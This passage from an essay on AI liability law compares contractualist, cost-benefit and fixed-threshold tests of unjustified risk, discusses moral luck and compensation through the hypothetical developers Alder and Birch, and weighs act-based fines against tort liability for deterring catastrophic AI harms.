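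Risk makes this method hard to apply because the strength of a person's complaint can depend on whether it is judged before or after the outcome is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism gives the example of Bob, who has benefited from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. If Bob's complaint is that he died, it outweighs anyone else's inconvenience, and the theory would forbid driving. If his complaint is only that he faced a small risk of dying, the benefits he got from cars probably outweighed that risk.

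Johann Frick defends the second approach, called *ex ante* contractualism, which judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's argument with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. Suppose full health is worth 10 units, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine then gives each child 8 units and the second an average of 9.99. Someone who cared only about one particular child would choose the second. The same is true for every child, so Frick concludes that we can justify the second vaccine to each of them, including those who die.

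To apply this to the developer, we need to know who is in danger. Suppose the $1 trillion represents 100,000 deaths at $10 million each, and the victims could be any of the world's 8 billion people. Skipping the precaution then raises each person's risk of death by about one in 80 million, which is worth 12.5 cents at $10 million per life. Suppose also that the developer passes its saving on to 100 million customers, who get $3 each. Contractualists do not measure complaints in dollars, but the figures show roughly how large each complaint is. A bystander could complain of losing 12.5 cents if the developer skipped the precaution, and a customer of losing almost $3 if the developer took it. The customer's complaint is stronger, so the developer may skip the precaution. Hand's formula gives the opposite answer because it adds up 8 billion losses of 12.5 cents.

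That result counts heavily against Frick's test as a basis for law on catastrophic risk. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a similar case, in which a government can stop a deadly pathogen only by releasing a lesser hazard. If it is released over Florida, a man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg. If it is released over California, it will kill exactly one of 40 million people, someone with a certain genetic predisposition. Each Californian faces only a tiny risk, so Frick's test seems to favour California, but most people would choose Florida. Steuwer argues that the person with the predisposition is certain to die, even though nobody knows who it is, so their complaint should not be discounted. This works only if the victim's fate is already settled. If it depends on chance, as it might in an AI catastrophe, Steuwer discounts the complaint too.

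Rüger objects that what we know about the victims should not matter so much. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and offers a choice between shooting one of them dead and slightly disfiguring the other 25. If we can see who will die, contractualists agree that we should save that person. If the boxes are painted so that we can't see inside, letting the villain shoot the one gives each hostage better prospects, so Frick has to recommend it. Rüger thinks painting the boxes cannot change what we should do, and prefers a version of contractualism based on outcomes.

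Judging by outcomes would protect the public better in the developer's case. Steuwer suggests that supporters of this approach should consider whoever turns out worst off and discount that person's complaint by the chance that nobody is harmed. The developer would then compare a $3 saving with a death discounted to one chance in 1,000, or one in 10,000 if the added risk is 0.01 percentage points, and should take the precaution either way. But driving in a large city will almost certainly kill someone, so driving is hard to justify under this version.

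Contractualism is more helpful on consent and on the unequal spread of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with air travel but lives under a flight path, where falling debris kills him. Unlike a passenger, he never stood to gain from flying. Contractualists can reply that Jeb benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own aims even if this puts others at slight risk. The reply is much less convincing if the risk falls on a few people. If all 100,000 possible deaths were in one city of a million people, skipping the precaution would add one chance in 10,000 to each resident's risk of death. At the same price per life, avoiding that risk is worth $1,000 to each resident, so even Frick's test would require the precaution. Hand's formula would give the same answer as before, because the total expected harm has not changed.

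In another of Scanlon's examples, a city has to remove hazardous waste, so it puts up a barrier and warns people to stay indoors. Someone who ignores the warning and climbs the barrier has little claim against the officials. The warning matters because it gives people a way to avoid the harm. An AI company's customers can perhaps accept some risks to themselves by agreeing to its terms of use, but they cannot accept the risk of a pandemic for everyone else. A warning would not help people who had nowhere safe to go.

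Critics doubt that contractualism can settle real disputes. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, argues that cautious people could reasonably reject a level of risk that others would accept. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that the *ex ante* version works only for a small set of stylised cases. Human extinction poses a further difficulty because, although everyone alive at the time could object to the conduct that caused it, there would be no future people to do so.

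### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often avoid such comparisons by setting a limit in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed these limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and considered whether AI should have them too. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

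The argument for a limit assumes that some risks are too great whatever it would take to reduce them, and that someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a number. If both are true, the operator must reduce a risk above the limit or stop. The regulator considers benefits when setting the limit, and the operator cannot use them afterwards to justify exceeding it. Koessler and colleagues think this would make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

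Many industries set an upper and a lower limit on risk. Between them, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means taking every precaution whose cost is not "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. This is Hand's formula with a bias towards safety. At 0.01 points, the developer's precaution costs three times the loss it would prevent. Under Hand's formula the developer could skip it, but a regulator might well decide that three to one is not grossly disproportionate.

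Regulators also tend to set separate limits for the risk to an individual and the risk of killing many people at once. A common limit for individuals is one in a million per year. If skipping the precaution creates a year-long danger that could strike anyone in the world, the added risk of one in 80 million is well within that limit. Limits on large accidents can be far stricter. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N² per year, so the permitted probability falls a hundredfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. For 100,000 deaths, the limit would be one in ten trillion. An added probability of 0.1 percentage points would be ten billion times that limit, and 0.01 points would be a billion times it.

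| Test | Skipping adds 0.1 points | Skipping adds 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand formula** | Take the precaution | May skip it |
| **Contractualism, judged by prospects** | May skip it if the danger is worldwide | May skip it if the danger is worldwide |
| **Contractualism, judged by outcomes** | Take the precaution | Take the precaution |
| **Individual limit of one in a million** | Within the limit if the danger is worldwide | Within the limit if the danger is worldwide |
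| **Dutch limit for large accidents** | Far over the limit | Far over the limit |

The Dutch regulator did not have AI in mind, and nobody could show that a model's risk was below one in ten trillion. Limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically, so even a precise limit can be fairly arbitrary.

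How strict a limit is also depends on what it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If an AI law set a limit for each model, a developer could release ten models that each met the limit but together posed too much risk. For dangers that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure the increase that AI causes. But they warn against letting a company count the models its competitors are expected to release as part of the baseline. Each company could then use its competitors' recklessness to excuse its own.

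They recommend that risk limits should inform decisions about AI but not determine them, because risk estimates are still too unreliable. They also think regulators should ideally set the limits, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Companies would use the limits to help decide which model capabilities call for extra safeguards, and would then mainly test for those capabilities.

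### Whose estimate counts

All of these tests require a probability of harm, and in the invented case a tenfold difference in that probability is enough to reverse the result of Hand's test. The law could base the probability on what the developer believed, what it should have known, or the facts.

If the developer's belief determines whether a risk is unjustified, a company can protect itself by being optimistic or by not investigating the risks. Judging the risk by all the facts, known or not, causes a different problem, because someone who knew everything about a model and its future users might know whether its release would end in disaster. A reckless release that turned out well would then have been safe all along, and a regulator could seldom identify an unjustified risk until the outcome was known. This would make an act-centred trigger almost outcome-based. Frick avoids the problem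 by using probabilities that reflect the available evidence.

Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected. In the barge case, the Second Circuit thought it "not beyond reasonable expectation" that hurried workers in a busy wartime harbour might be careless with the ropes. If the AI developer believed that skipping the precaution added 0.01 points, but ordinary testing would have shown 0.1, it failed to take reasonable care. It also could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors tested no better. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one.

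This standard is less helpful if competent experts disagree by a factor of 100. If some think skipping the precaution adds 0.01 points and others think it adds 1 point, the expected loss is anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. One response is to average the estimates, weighting each by its credibility. The higher estimate then dominates, because a weight of just over 2 percent brings the average above the break-even point of 0.03. That is a strong argument for caution if the pessimists are competent. But it also means that one alarming, badly founded estimate could decide the case, so a court would have to judge who counted as an expert.

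Courts do not usually average expert estimates of risk, and the burden of proof may matter more. If the state must prove that the added risk was above 0.03 points, a developer with one credible expert who gives a low estimate will often win. If the developer must prove that the risk was lower, it will often lose on the same evidence. A legislature that writes "unreasonable risk" into a statute but leaves the burden of proof to general rules can therefore leave those rules to decide the outcome.

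Better estimates would narrow the disagreement, but no one has all the information needed to make them. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers. A company also has an incentive to produce low estimates if the release of its model depends on them. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people about different steps towards a biological attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result.

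### "Unreasonable", "material" and "significant"

California's SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", but it did not define the term. The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive, and the list did not include the cost of a precaution or the benefits of the model. A court would probably have considered both anyway, because "reasonable" is the standard used in negligence law. The term is therefore closest to Hand's formula, and a developer could have argued that a 0.01-point risk was reasonable because removing it cost too much.

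Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals, uses a different test, "foreseeable and material risk." It takes this wording from existing state law and recommends following the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a later California statute. "Foreseeable" is about evidence, and "material" seems to set a minimum size. Neither word requires weighing the risk against the cost of precautions, so the phrase resembles a fixed limit without a number. It identifies the dangers that a developer must deal with, but a risk that meets this test can still be worth taking. Even the 0.01-point version of the invented case, with an expected loss of $100 million, would probably meet this test.

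One option in Anthropic's framework attaches more serious consequences to a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". An agency could seek fines or block further releases if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found such a risk despite the developer's safeguards. This also resembles an upper limit on risk without a number. One suggested check on the agency's power would stop it from acting on its own risk assessment, so it would have to rely on the developer's or the evaluator's.

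Other texts divide in a similar way. The EU's AI Act calls for measures "proportionate to the risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, which is close to Hand's test. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", which is the language of fixed limits. None of these phrases mentions whether the people in danger consented or stood to gain. Numerical limits can reflect such concerns. For example, American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

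A common objection is that words like "unreasonable" are too vague to guide anyone. A developer has to decide before release whether a risk is reasonable, and may learn only years later, from a court, whether it was right. If experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100, an honest company cannot work out for itself whether it is complying, and officials could use the uncertainty to punish companies they dislike.

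Defenders reply that negligence law has long relied on equally vague words. Hand reviewed barge cases going back to 1843 and found "no general rule" about when an attendant could leave. He decided the case anyway, and his narrow ruling about working hours gave other barge owners definite guidance. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards for AI can help give "reasonable" a definite meaning in the same way. SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider industry best practice and official guidance, and to state their own protocols precisely enough for an outsider to check compliance.

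The reply is partly right, but Hand could learn from more than a dozen similar disputes because barges often broke loose. Courts may never see a second AI catastrophe of the same kind, so they would have to learn what is reasonable from cases in which little or nothing had gone wrong. They can hear such cases only if the law allows enforcement before serious harm. Replacing the words with a numerical limit would not remove the uncertainty either. If the limit were one in a million and a developer's experts gave estimates ranging from one in ten million to one in 100,000, the developer still would not know whether it could release the model.

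## Whether the outcome should change what a developer owes

Whether a risk is justified is settled when someone takes it, so two developers who take the same risk on the same evidence are equally at fault. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, find the same flaw in their models before release. Their test results match and both could fix the flaw, but each releases its model anyway to save money. One of Alder's customers happens to give its model a task that sets off the flaw. The model shuts down part of a power grid, and 200 people die. None of Birch's customers gives its model such a task, and the model harms nobody.

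Whether Alder should owe more than Birch depends on whether the law is ordering them to stop, punishing them, or making them pay compensation.

The order to stop is the easiest of these to settle, because it concerns the danger that remains. Birch's model still has the flaw, so Birch should have to withdraw or repair it just as Alder should. A court that could stop only Alder would let Birch carry on because Birch's customers had been lucky. If Alder has already shut its model down, the order to Birch is more urgent. The 200 deaths may show that the flaw was worse than anyone thought, but that is true of the flaw in both models.

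### Punishment and luck

The case for punishing the two companies equally is based on what they could control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out the Control Principle, that we may judge people morally for something only to the extent that it was under their control. So we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in ways that neither could control. Alder controlled the release of its model but not which tasks its customers would set.

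Ordinary moral judgments conflict with this principle. Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself for a death if a child runs out and he cannot stop in time, but he has only a little to reproach himself for if he never has to brake suddenly, even though his negligence is the same in both cases. Nagel found both the principle and the judgments compelling, and thought that anyone who applied the principle consistently would have almost nothing left to judge, because people don't choose their temperaments or the situations that test them either. Birch did not choose its rivals, and it might have fixed its flaw if one of them had not been about to launch a similar product.

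The criminal-law theorists Alexander, Ferzan and Morse argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that the harm an act causes makes no difference to what the wrongdoer deserves. Walen explains in a review of the book that they assume normal people control their choices whatever their circumstances, but lose control of the results once they have "unleashed a risk of harm". *Results don't Matter* (Ferzan and Alexander, 2011) concludes that a culpable choice to risk harming others for insufficient reasons is both necessary and sufficient for blame and punishment. On this view, Alder and Birch deserve the same punishment because both made that choice. The view leaves open how severe that punishment should be, so a legislature could give both of them the harsher punishment the public wants for Alder or the milder one it wants for Birch.

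Michael Zimmerman takes a position in between, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. He thinks a successful murderer is responsible for more than a failed one, because someone died, but is no more blameworthy. On this view, a court could record that Alder's release killed 200 people and still fine both companies the same amount.

Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* offers a way to defend unequal punishments without saying that Alder is more to blame. In its main example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, and only Dee hits. Lewis considers the usual reasons for punishing Dee more and rejects them. One is that Dee's success is some evidence that he tried harder. Lewis replies that it is poor evidence, and that even if the old tended to try harder than the young, it would be unjust to punish attackers more severely for being old.

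He then imagines a court that punishes a risk with an equal risk. An attacker who exposed a victim to an 80 percent chance of death must draw from ten straws, eight of them short, and the state executes anyone who draws a short one. Next, Lewis replaces the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, in which the attacker loses if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, he drops the re-enactment and lets the original crime decide, so the attacker loses if the real victim dies. Courts already treat murder and attempted murder this way, so Lewis suggests that they in effect sentence Dee and Dum to the same lottery, with equal odds for equal wrongs, even though the two men's fates differ.

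Lewis was not convinced that this lottery is fair. People accept lotteries as a fair way to assign indivisible burdens, such as dangerous duties. But it seems wrong for a state that knows two people are equally guilty to arrange for one to suffer far more than the other. Lewis thought the lottery's defenders had the better argument, but that the lottery was probably unjust for reasons he could not explain.

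Even if the lottery is fair, it does not justify letting Birch go unpunished. Lewis gave the winners a short prison sentence, because people would find it hard to take a trial seriously if they knew in advance that the defendant would suffer nothing. SB 1047's final text might have imposed no penalty on Birch.

Even under the lottery, a court must find that the developer took an unjustified risk before it can punish the developer, and to do that it would have to listen to most of the experts it would need to measure the risk. The lottery does remove one question. If the crime itself serves as the draw, nobody has to decide whether the victim faced an 80 percent or a 40 percent chance of death. That would be useful for AI when experts disagree by a factor of 100.

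### Endangering people and attacking them

Dee and Dum wanted to kill, whereas Alder and Birch wanted to save money. In *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff argues that luck matters differently in attacks and in cases of carelessness. An attacker who misses has failed and can be glad about it only after a change of heart, whereas a careless driver who hits nobody has not failed at anything and can be relieved straight away. Duff therefore asks whether failure should reduce an attacker's punishment, but whether causing a death should increase a careless driver's.

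Duff thinks a careless driver who kills someone should be punished more than one who nearly does, because killing someone is worse even if the carelessness was the same. But he wants the increase to be modest. He argues that the criminal law should not pry into people's feelings and that careless driving does not show indifference to death, so the court should presume that a driver who has killed someone is already distressed by it. The sentence then needs only to reinforce that distress. When Duff wrote in 2008, the maximum penalty in the UK was a fine for careless driving and five years in prison for causing death by careless driving, a gap he thought too large for luck to justify.

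Duff was writing about people, and his reason for keeping the increase in punishment modest is weaker for companies. A court could presume that Alder's executives are distressed, but a company has no feelings. His argument therefore supports a modest increase in any sentence for the executives but does not settle how large the company's fine should be. His claim that causing deaths is a worse wrong than risking them does not depend on anyone's feelings, so it could also apply to the company.

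Duff also limits which deaths should increase a penalty. If an uninsured driver kills someone, the lack of insurance did not make the driving dangerous, so the death should not increase the penalty for being uninsured. Similarly, suppose a developer files a safety report late and its model later causes deaths through a flaw the report would not have revealed. The developer deserves a penalty for filing late, but the deaths should not increase it.

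Prosecutors could not charge Birch with an attempt, because it did not intend to hurt anyone. They would need an offence of endangerment. Duff points out in *Criminalizing Endangerment* that English and American law criminalise attempts in general but have no equally general offence of endangering people. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, includes an offence of reckless endangerment, which covers risks of serious physical injury. English law covers only particular kinds of danger. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) describes penal codes as "rife" with these narrower offences. A legislature that wanted to be sure of covering reckless releases of AI models could add another, or create a civil penalty that does not depend on harm.

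None of these theories supports a law that punishes developers only after harm. They differ on whether Alder should face a larger penalty than Birch, but under all of them the state may punish Birch. A fair law would therefore impose most of the penalty for the release and perhaps add some for the deaths. How large the penalties must be to change companies' behaviour is a separate question.

### Compensation

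Birch has nobody to compensate. The state could make it pay $1 billion, but that would be a fine or a tax. Alder owes money to 200 families because they have lost someone. Compensation is where luck makes the greatest difference to what the two companies owe.

Philosophers call the principle behind such payments corrective justice. It requires someone who wrongfully causes a loss to put it right, as far as money can. In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), Ernest Weinrib treats the wrong and the injury as parts of a single relationship. The defendant's violation of the victim's right both entitles the victim to claim and obliges the defendant to pay. Jules Coleman, in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), bases compensation on a duty to repair wrongful losses for which one is responsible, but Birch has nothing to repair under either account.

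Alder owes a fortune for a choice no worse than Birch's, but compensation does not measure blame. Someone has to bear the loss, and if Alder does not, it stays with the families, who did nothing wrong and had far worse luck than Alder. This is a good reason for Alder to pay, but a weaker reason for it to pay alone. A legislature could make every developer contribute to a fund according to the risk it created, and Birch would then contribute as much as Alder. Coleman accepted that a community may arrange compensation without making each wrongdoer pay its own victims. Such a fund would remove most of the effect of luck on what each company pays, but it would still compensate only people who had suffered a loss.

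In *Unrealized Torts*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) defend the rule that a private claim requires an injury. They maintain that tort law has no equivalent to the criminal law of attempts, and that a heightened risk of illness is not the injury that negligence law requires. In their view, tort is a system of civil recourse, which gives a victim the power to act against a wrongdoer through the courts only once the wrong is complete. They add that the rule is hard to explain if tort law exists mainly to deter carelessness, since Birch was as careless as Alder.

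Claims for medical monitoring challenge this rule. Suppose a company sells a diet drug that may cause disease years later. The people who took it feel well but need regular tests, and they ask a court to make the company provide them. The Kentucky Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 2002, holding that "[w]ith no injury there can be no cause of action" (quoted in Schwartz and Appel, 2024). Courts in some other states allow these claims. The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of American law, has drafted a rule that would also allow them. People could recover the cost of monitoring without any present bodily harm if the company's wrongful conduct had exposed them to a significant risk of serious future harm and the exposure made monitoring reasonable and necessary.

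Critics of medical monitoring claims worry about how many people could sue. *Medical Monitoring for Pharmaceutical Injuries* warns that a very large population may be exposed to a drug, and recommends that courts allow these claims sparingly. Geistfeld (2024) replies that the states that allow them have not been overwhelmed with lawsuits. He thinks the harder question is whether, in principle, people with no bodily injury should recover for a purely financial loss.

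There is a good case that people exposed to a toxic substance should be able to recover the cost of medical tests, because they would not otherwise have had to spend that money. The claim is for the cost of responding to the risk, so the risk itself need not count as an injury. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *Should Victims of Exposure to a Toxic Substance Have an Independent Claim*, mention that damages are hard to collect after a long delay, which is a practical reason to allow early claims. *Tortious Toxics* (2001) goes further and argues that toxic exposure wrongs people's autonomy and dignity before any illness appears, so it resembles battery or trespass more than negligence. That would let people sue over the exposure even if they had spent nothing.

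If Birch's flaw became public, a power company might spend $2 million checking whether the model could damage its grid. That loss would resemble the cost of medical tests, though no court has to treat the two alike. The comparison works best if the developer endangered an identifiable group, such as the operators of one kind of control system. If it endangered everybody, almost anyone could buy some protection and charge the developer for it.

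### A catastrophe that leaves no court

Now suppose the flaw could kill everyone, or so many people that no court survived. Alder would pay no compensation, because nobody would be left to claim it or order it. Lewis's lottery would also fail, because the developer that won would get a light penalty and the developer that lost would get none. Any extra punishment Duff would add for causing deaths would come too late. The state could penalise only the release itself, and would have to do so before the disaster.

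The political theorist Catriona McKinnon has proposed an international crime, postericide, to fill this gap. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". The conduct must create or worsen what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that could wipe out humanity if it continued, but nobody has to have died. McKinnon compares the offence to drunk driving, for which a prosecutor must show only that the driver was over the limit, not that the particular journey was dangerous. She bases the crime on the damage that near extinction would do to people's security, so her argument does not depend on what would be bad about having no future generations.

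Most of McKinnon's 2017 examples concern the climate. The University of Exeter's *Manuscript workshop on Postericide*, an announcement for a February 2026 discussion of her forthcoming book, also lists "AI gone rogue" as a possible case. If the flaw in the two models were serious enough, the people responsible at Alder and Birch would be equally guilty of postericide, whichever company was lucky. A rival proposal in *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* would create a crime of omnicide limited to the intentional destruction of humanity, which would cover a terrorist but hardly any developer.

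The comparison with drunk driving is weakest for AI. Legislators can set an alcohol limit from data on how often drivers kill people at various blood alcohol levels, but they have no such record for human extinction. McKinnon replies that precise probabilities don't matter above some minimal likelihood if three conditions, taken from the philosopher Henry Shue, hold: (1) the possible loss is massive, (2) the mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are building up, and (3) prevention doesn't cost too much. Climate change meets the second condition fairly well, but McKinnon herself puts AI among the dangers with much less evidence or reliable theory, so a prosecutor might have to prove that the extinction mechanism existed.

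An offence defined by a type of conduct can catch people whose own conduct was safe. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* justifies such offences by the harm-prevention principle, but holds that this principle alone is a reason to regulate conduct, not to criminalise it. This is awkward for McKinnon, who wants to condemn postericide as one of the worst crimes.

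Courts would face other difficulties. McKinnon acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment and that its existing offences require intention. International courts try individuals, but the decision to release a model may involve a board, several executives and hundreds of engineers. Under her definition of recklessness, a defendant must also have been conscious that the danger was impermissible. An executive who sincerely believed the model was safe would therefore escape conviction, even if ordinary testing would have shown otherwise.

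McKinnon also concedes two practical objections. A crime aimed at very powerful people might further weaken fragile international institutions, and it might lead those people to hide what they were doing, which could increase the danger. The second objection is especially serious for AI, because a company can hide a bad test result much more easily than a country can hide its coal plants.

A national legislature could act on much of her argument without a treaty, since domestic criminal law already includes offences of endangerment. It could criminalise releasing a model in reckless disregard of a catastrophic risk, and require testing so that executives could not escape liability by staying ignorant. But a prosecution begins after the release, which would be too late if the model killed everyone, so someone would also need the power to stop the release.

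## How well each trigger deters when harm is rare and delayed

A penalty that a developer deserves may still be too small, or come too late, to change what it does. Economists who study deterrence ask which legal rules lead companies to take the precautions that are worth their cost, and they count the cost of enforcing each rule. Deterrence depends on what Alder and Birch each expected when they decided to release their models, not on whether Alder deserves a larger penalty than Birch.

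The standard comparison comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement partly by when the state acts, and *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) develops the scheme. The state can prevent an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir or locking the doors of a power plant. It can impose an act-based sanction, such as a fine on a hotel that has no sprinklers, whether or not the hotel ever burns. Or it can wait for an injury and impose a harm-based sanction, such as damages. Prevention and act-based sanctions both have act-centred triggers, but of the two, only prevention removes a company's option to break the rule and pay the fine.

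*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that bear on the choice between lawsuits and regulation. One is who knows more about the risk. In an example from Shavell's later work, officials do not know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, so they cannot set a sensible penalty for leaving it there, but a court can measure the injury once it happens. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and the person using it does not, the threat of a lawsuit will do little to make that person take care. For frontier AI, developers and governments each have some of the relevant knowledge.

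The other factors are whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to administer. Lawsuits cost less to administer because courts get involved only after an injury. Shavell guesses that penalising all the carelessness that might cause ordinary accidents would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does. This advantage is much smaller for frontier AI because a regulator would have only a few companies to watch.

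### A catastrophe larger than the developer

The developer in the earlier example can save $300 million by skipping a precaution. Skipping it adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $1 billion of expected harm. But if victims could reach only $100 billion of the developer's assets, that is the most it could lose. The added risk would then increase its expected liability by only $100 million, so it would profit from skipping the precaution.

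Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes an accident. A judgment for $100,000 has the same effect on that person as one for $30,000, so the threat of the larger judgment adds no deterrence. A judgment-proof company may take too little care, and may also enter a dangerous business that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough.

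The developer's expected liability shrinks further if it might escape a lawsuit or pay only much later.

| What the developer expects | Expected cost of skipping the precaution |
|---|---|
| **To pay the whole $1 trillion** | $1 billion |
| **To pay at most $100 billion** | $100 million |
| **To pay at most $100 billion, with a 50% chance of escaping suit** | $50 million |
| **The same, but ten years later, discounted at 10% a year** | About $19 million |

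A ten-year delay is quite possible. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that several years or even decades can pass between filing a tort claim and the final judgment. The harm itself may also take years to appear. If it did, and society discounted it at the same 10 percent, the expected harm would still be about $386 million and the precaution would be worth taking.

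Even a developer that could pay the full $1 trillion would skip the precaution, because its expected liability would be about $193 million, given the same chance of escaping liability and the same ten-year delay.

Now suppose that the state fines the developer for skipping the precaution, whether or not harm follows, and that inspectors detect the breach half the time. Any fine above $600 million would make skipping the precaution cost more, on average, than it saves. The threat works because the developer can easily afford to pay such a fine. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of doing 1,000 of harm. A harm-based sanction deters that person only if they have at least 500 to lose, but an act-based sanction that is sure to be imposed works on someone with 50. The difference grows as harm becomes rarer. Even if liability were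 prompt and certain once harm occurred, the AI developer would need $300 billion of reachable assets before a lawsuit could deter it, compared with $600 million for the fine.

A low cap can cancel this advantage. The July 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed penalties without harm, but limited the first one to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training. That limit would have reached $600 million only for a training run that used $6 billion of computing power. The state could instead raise the chance of detection. If it caught three breaches in four, a fine above $400 million would be enough to deter them. Shavell favours paying insiders who report violations, and this might work well for AI, since employees are likely to know which tests their company skipped.

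A $600 million fine is large enough to enforce the precaution, but the state still has to work out whether the precaution is worthwhile. One solution is to set the fine at the expected harm divided by the chance of detection, which here is $2 billion. The developer would then skip the precaution only if it cost more than the $1 billion of harm it prevents. A tax on risky conduct works similarly. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that creates a 1 percent chance of $1 million of harm. The firm could not pay for the harm, but it could pay a $10,000 tax on the risk. Both methods require the state to estimate the expected harm in advance, whereas a court that applies strict liability only has to measure harm that has already happened.

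Shavell also found in 1986 that a lack of assets weakens deterrence less under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a precaution that costs $300 million would cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.4 percent to 0.3 percent. Under strict liability, it lowers the developer's expected payment from $400 million to $300 million, so the developer saves only $100 million and has no financial reason to take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes no damages, so it saves the full $400 million and the precaution is worth taking.

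That result depends on how courts treat causation. If the catastrophe happened, the missing precaution would have had only a one in four chance of preventing it. Under the traditional rule, which Shavell describes in his 2005 survey, a defendant pays only if it is more likely than not to have caused the loss. A court that applied this rule to the missing precaution would award the victims nothing, so liability would give a developer that foresaw this no reason to take the precaution.

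### Where liability does better

Liability deters much better when the harm is smaller and more likely. Suppose the flaw threatens $5 billion of damage, and skipping the $300 million precaution raises the probability of that damage by 10 percentage points. The developer has the money to pay, so skipping adds $500 million to its expected liability, and it will take the precaution even if nobody in government knows the flaw exists. This depends on victims being able to sue successfully and fairly soon. Skipping would become profitable again if the developer had more than a 40 percent chance of escaping liability, or expected to pay more than about five years later.

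An act-centred trigger can also cause waste by enforcing a mistaken order. Suppose a regulator misjudges the risk and orders a $300 million precaution that prevents only $50 million of expected harm. The order wastes $250 million, and the threat of a $600 million fine enforces it as effectively as it would a good order. A developer that faced only liability would weigh the $300 million against at most $50 million in expected damages and rightly leave out the precaution.

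The regulator can be wrong most of the time and still do more good than harm. Ordering the precaution against the $1 trillion catastrophe produces a net gain of $700 million, while the bad order loses $250 million. If liability alone would lead developers to skip both precautions, a regulator that could not tell the two cases apart would produce a net gain by ordering both, as long as slightly more than a quarter of its orders were useful. The proportion would have to be higher if useful orders prevented less harm or compliance cost more than expected. For the $5 billion flaw, even a correct order adds nothing, because the developer would have taken the precaution anyway.

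Regulators can avoid many mistakes by choosing carefully what to regulate. Shavell notes that fire codes require sprinklers and marked exits, which are plainly worth having and easy to inspect, but seldom limit how much wood a hotel may keep in its basement. He leaves hazards such as oily rags in a restaurant's storage cupboard to the threat of lawsuits. In an AI company, protecting the model's weights from theft and running specified tests before release are like installing sprinklers. An inspector would have trouble measuring how hard the staff try to find faults that the tests miss, so that effort is more like the oily rags.

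A safety rule also leaves some risk that the company does not pay for. A factory that installs the required smoke scrubbers still pollutes a little, and regulation usually gives it no reason to produce less. Negligence has the same weakness, because a careful company owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability makes the company pay for those accidents, so it has to consider whether the activity is worth doing at all. An AI developer would have to consider whether to release a model that has passed every required test but may still be dangerous.

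### Using both triggers

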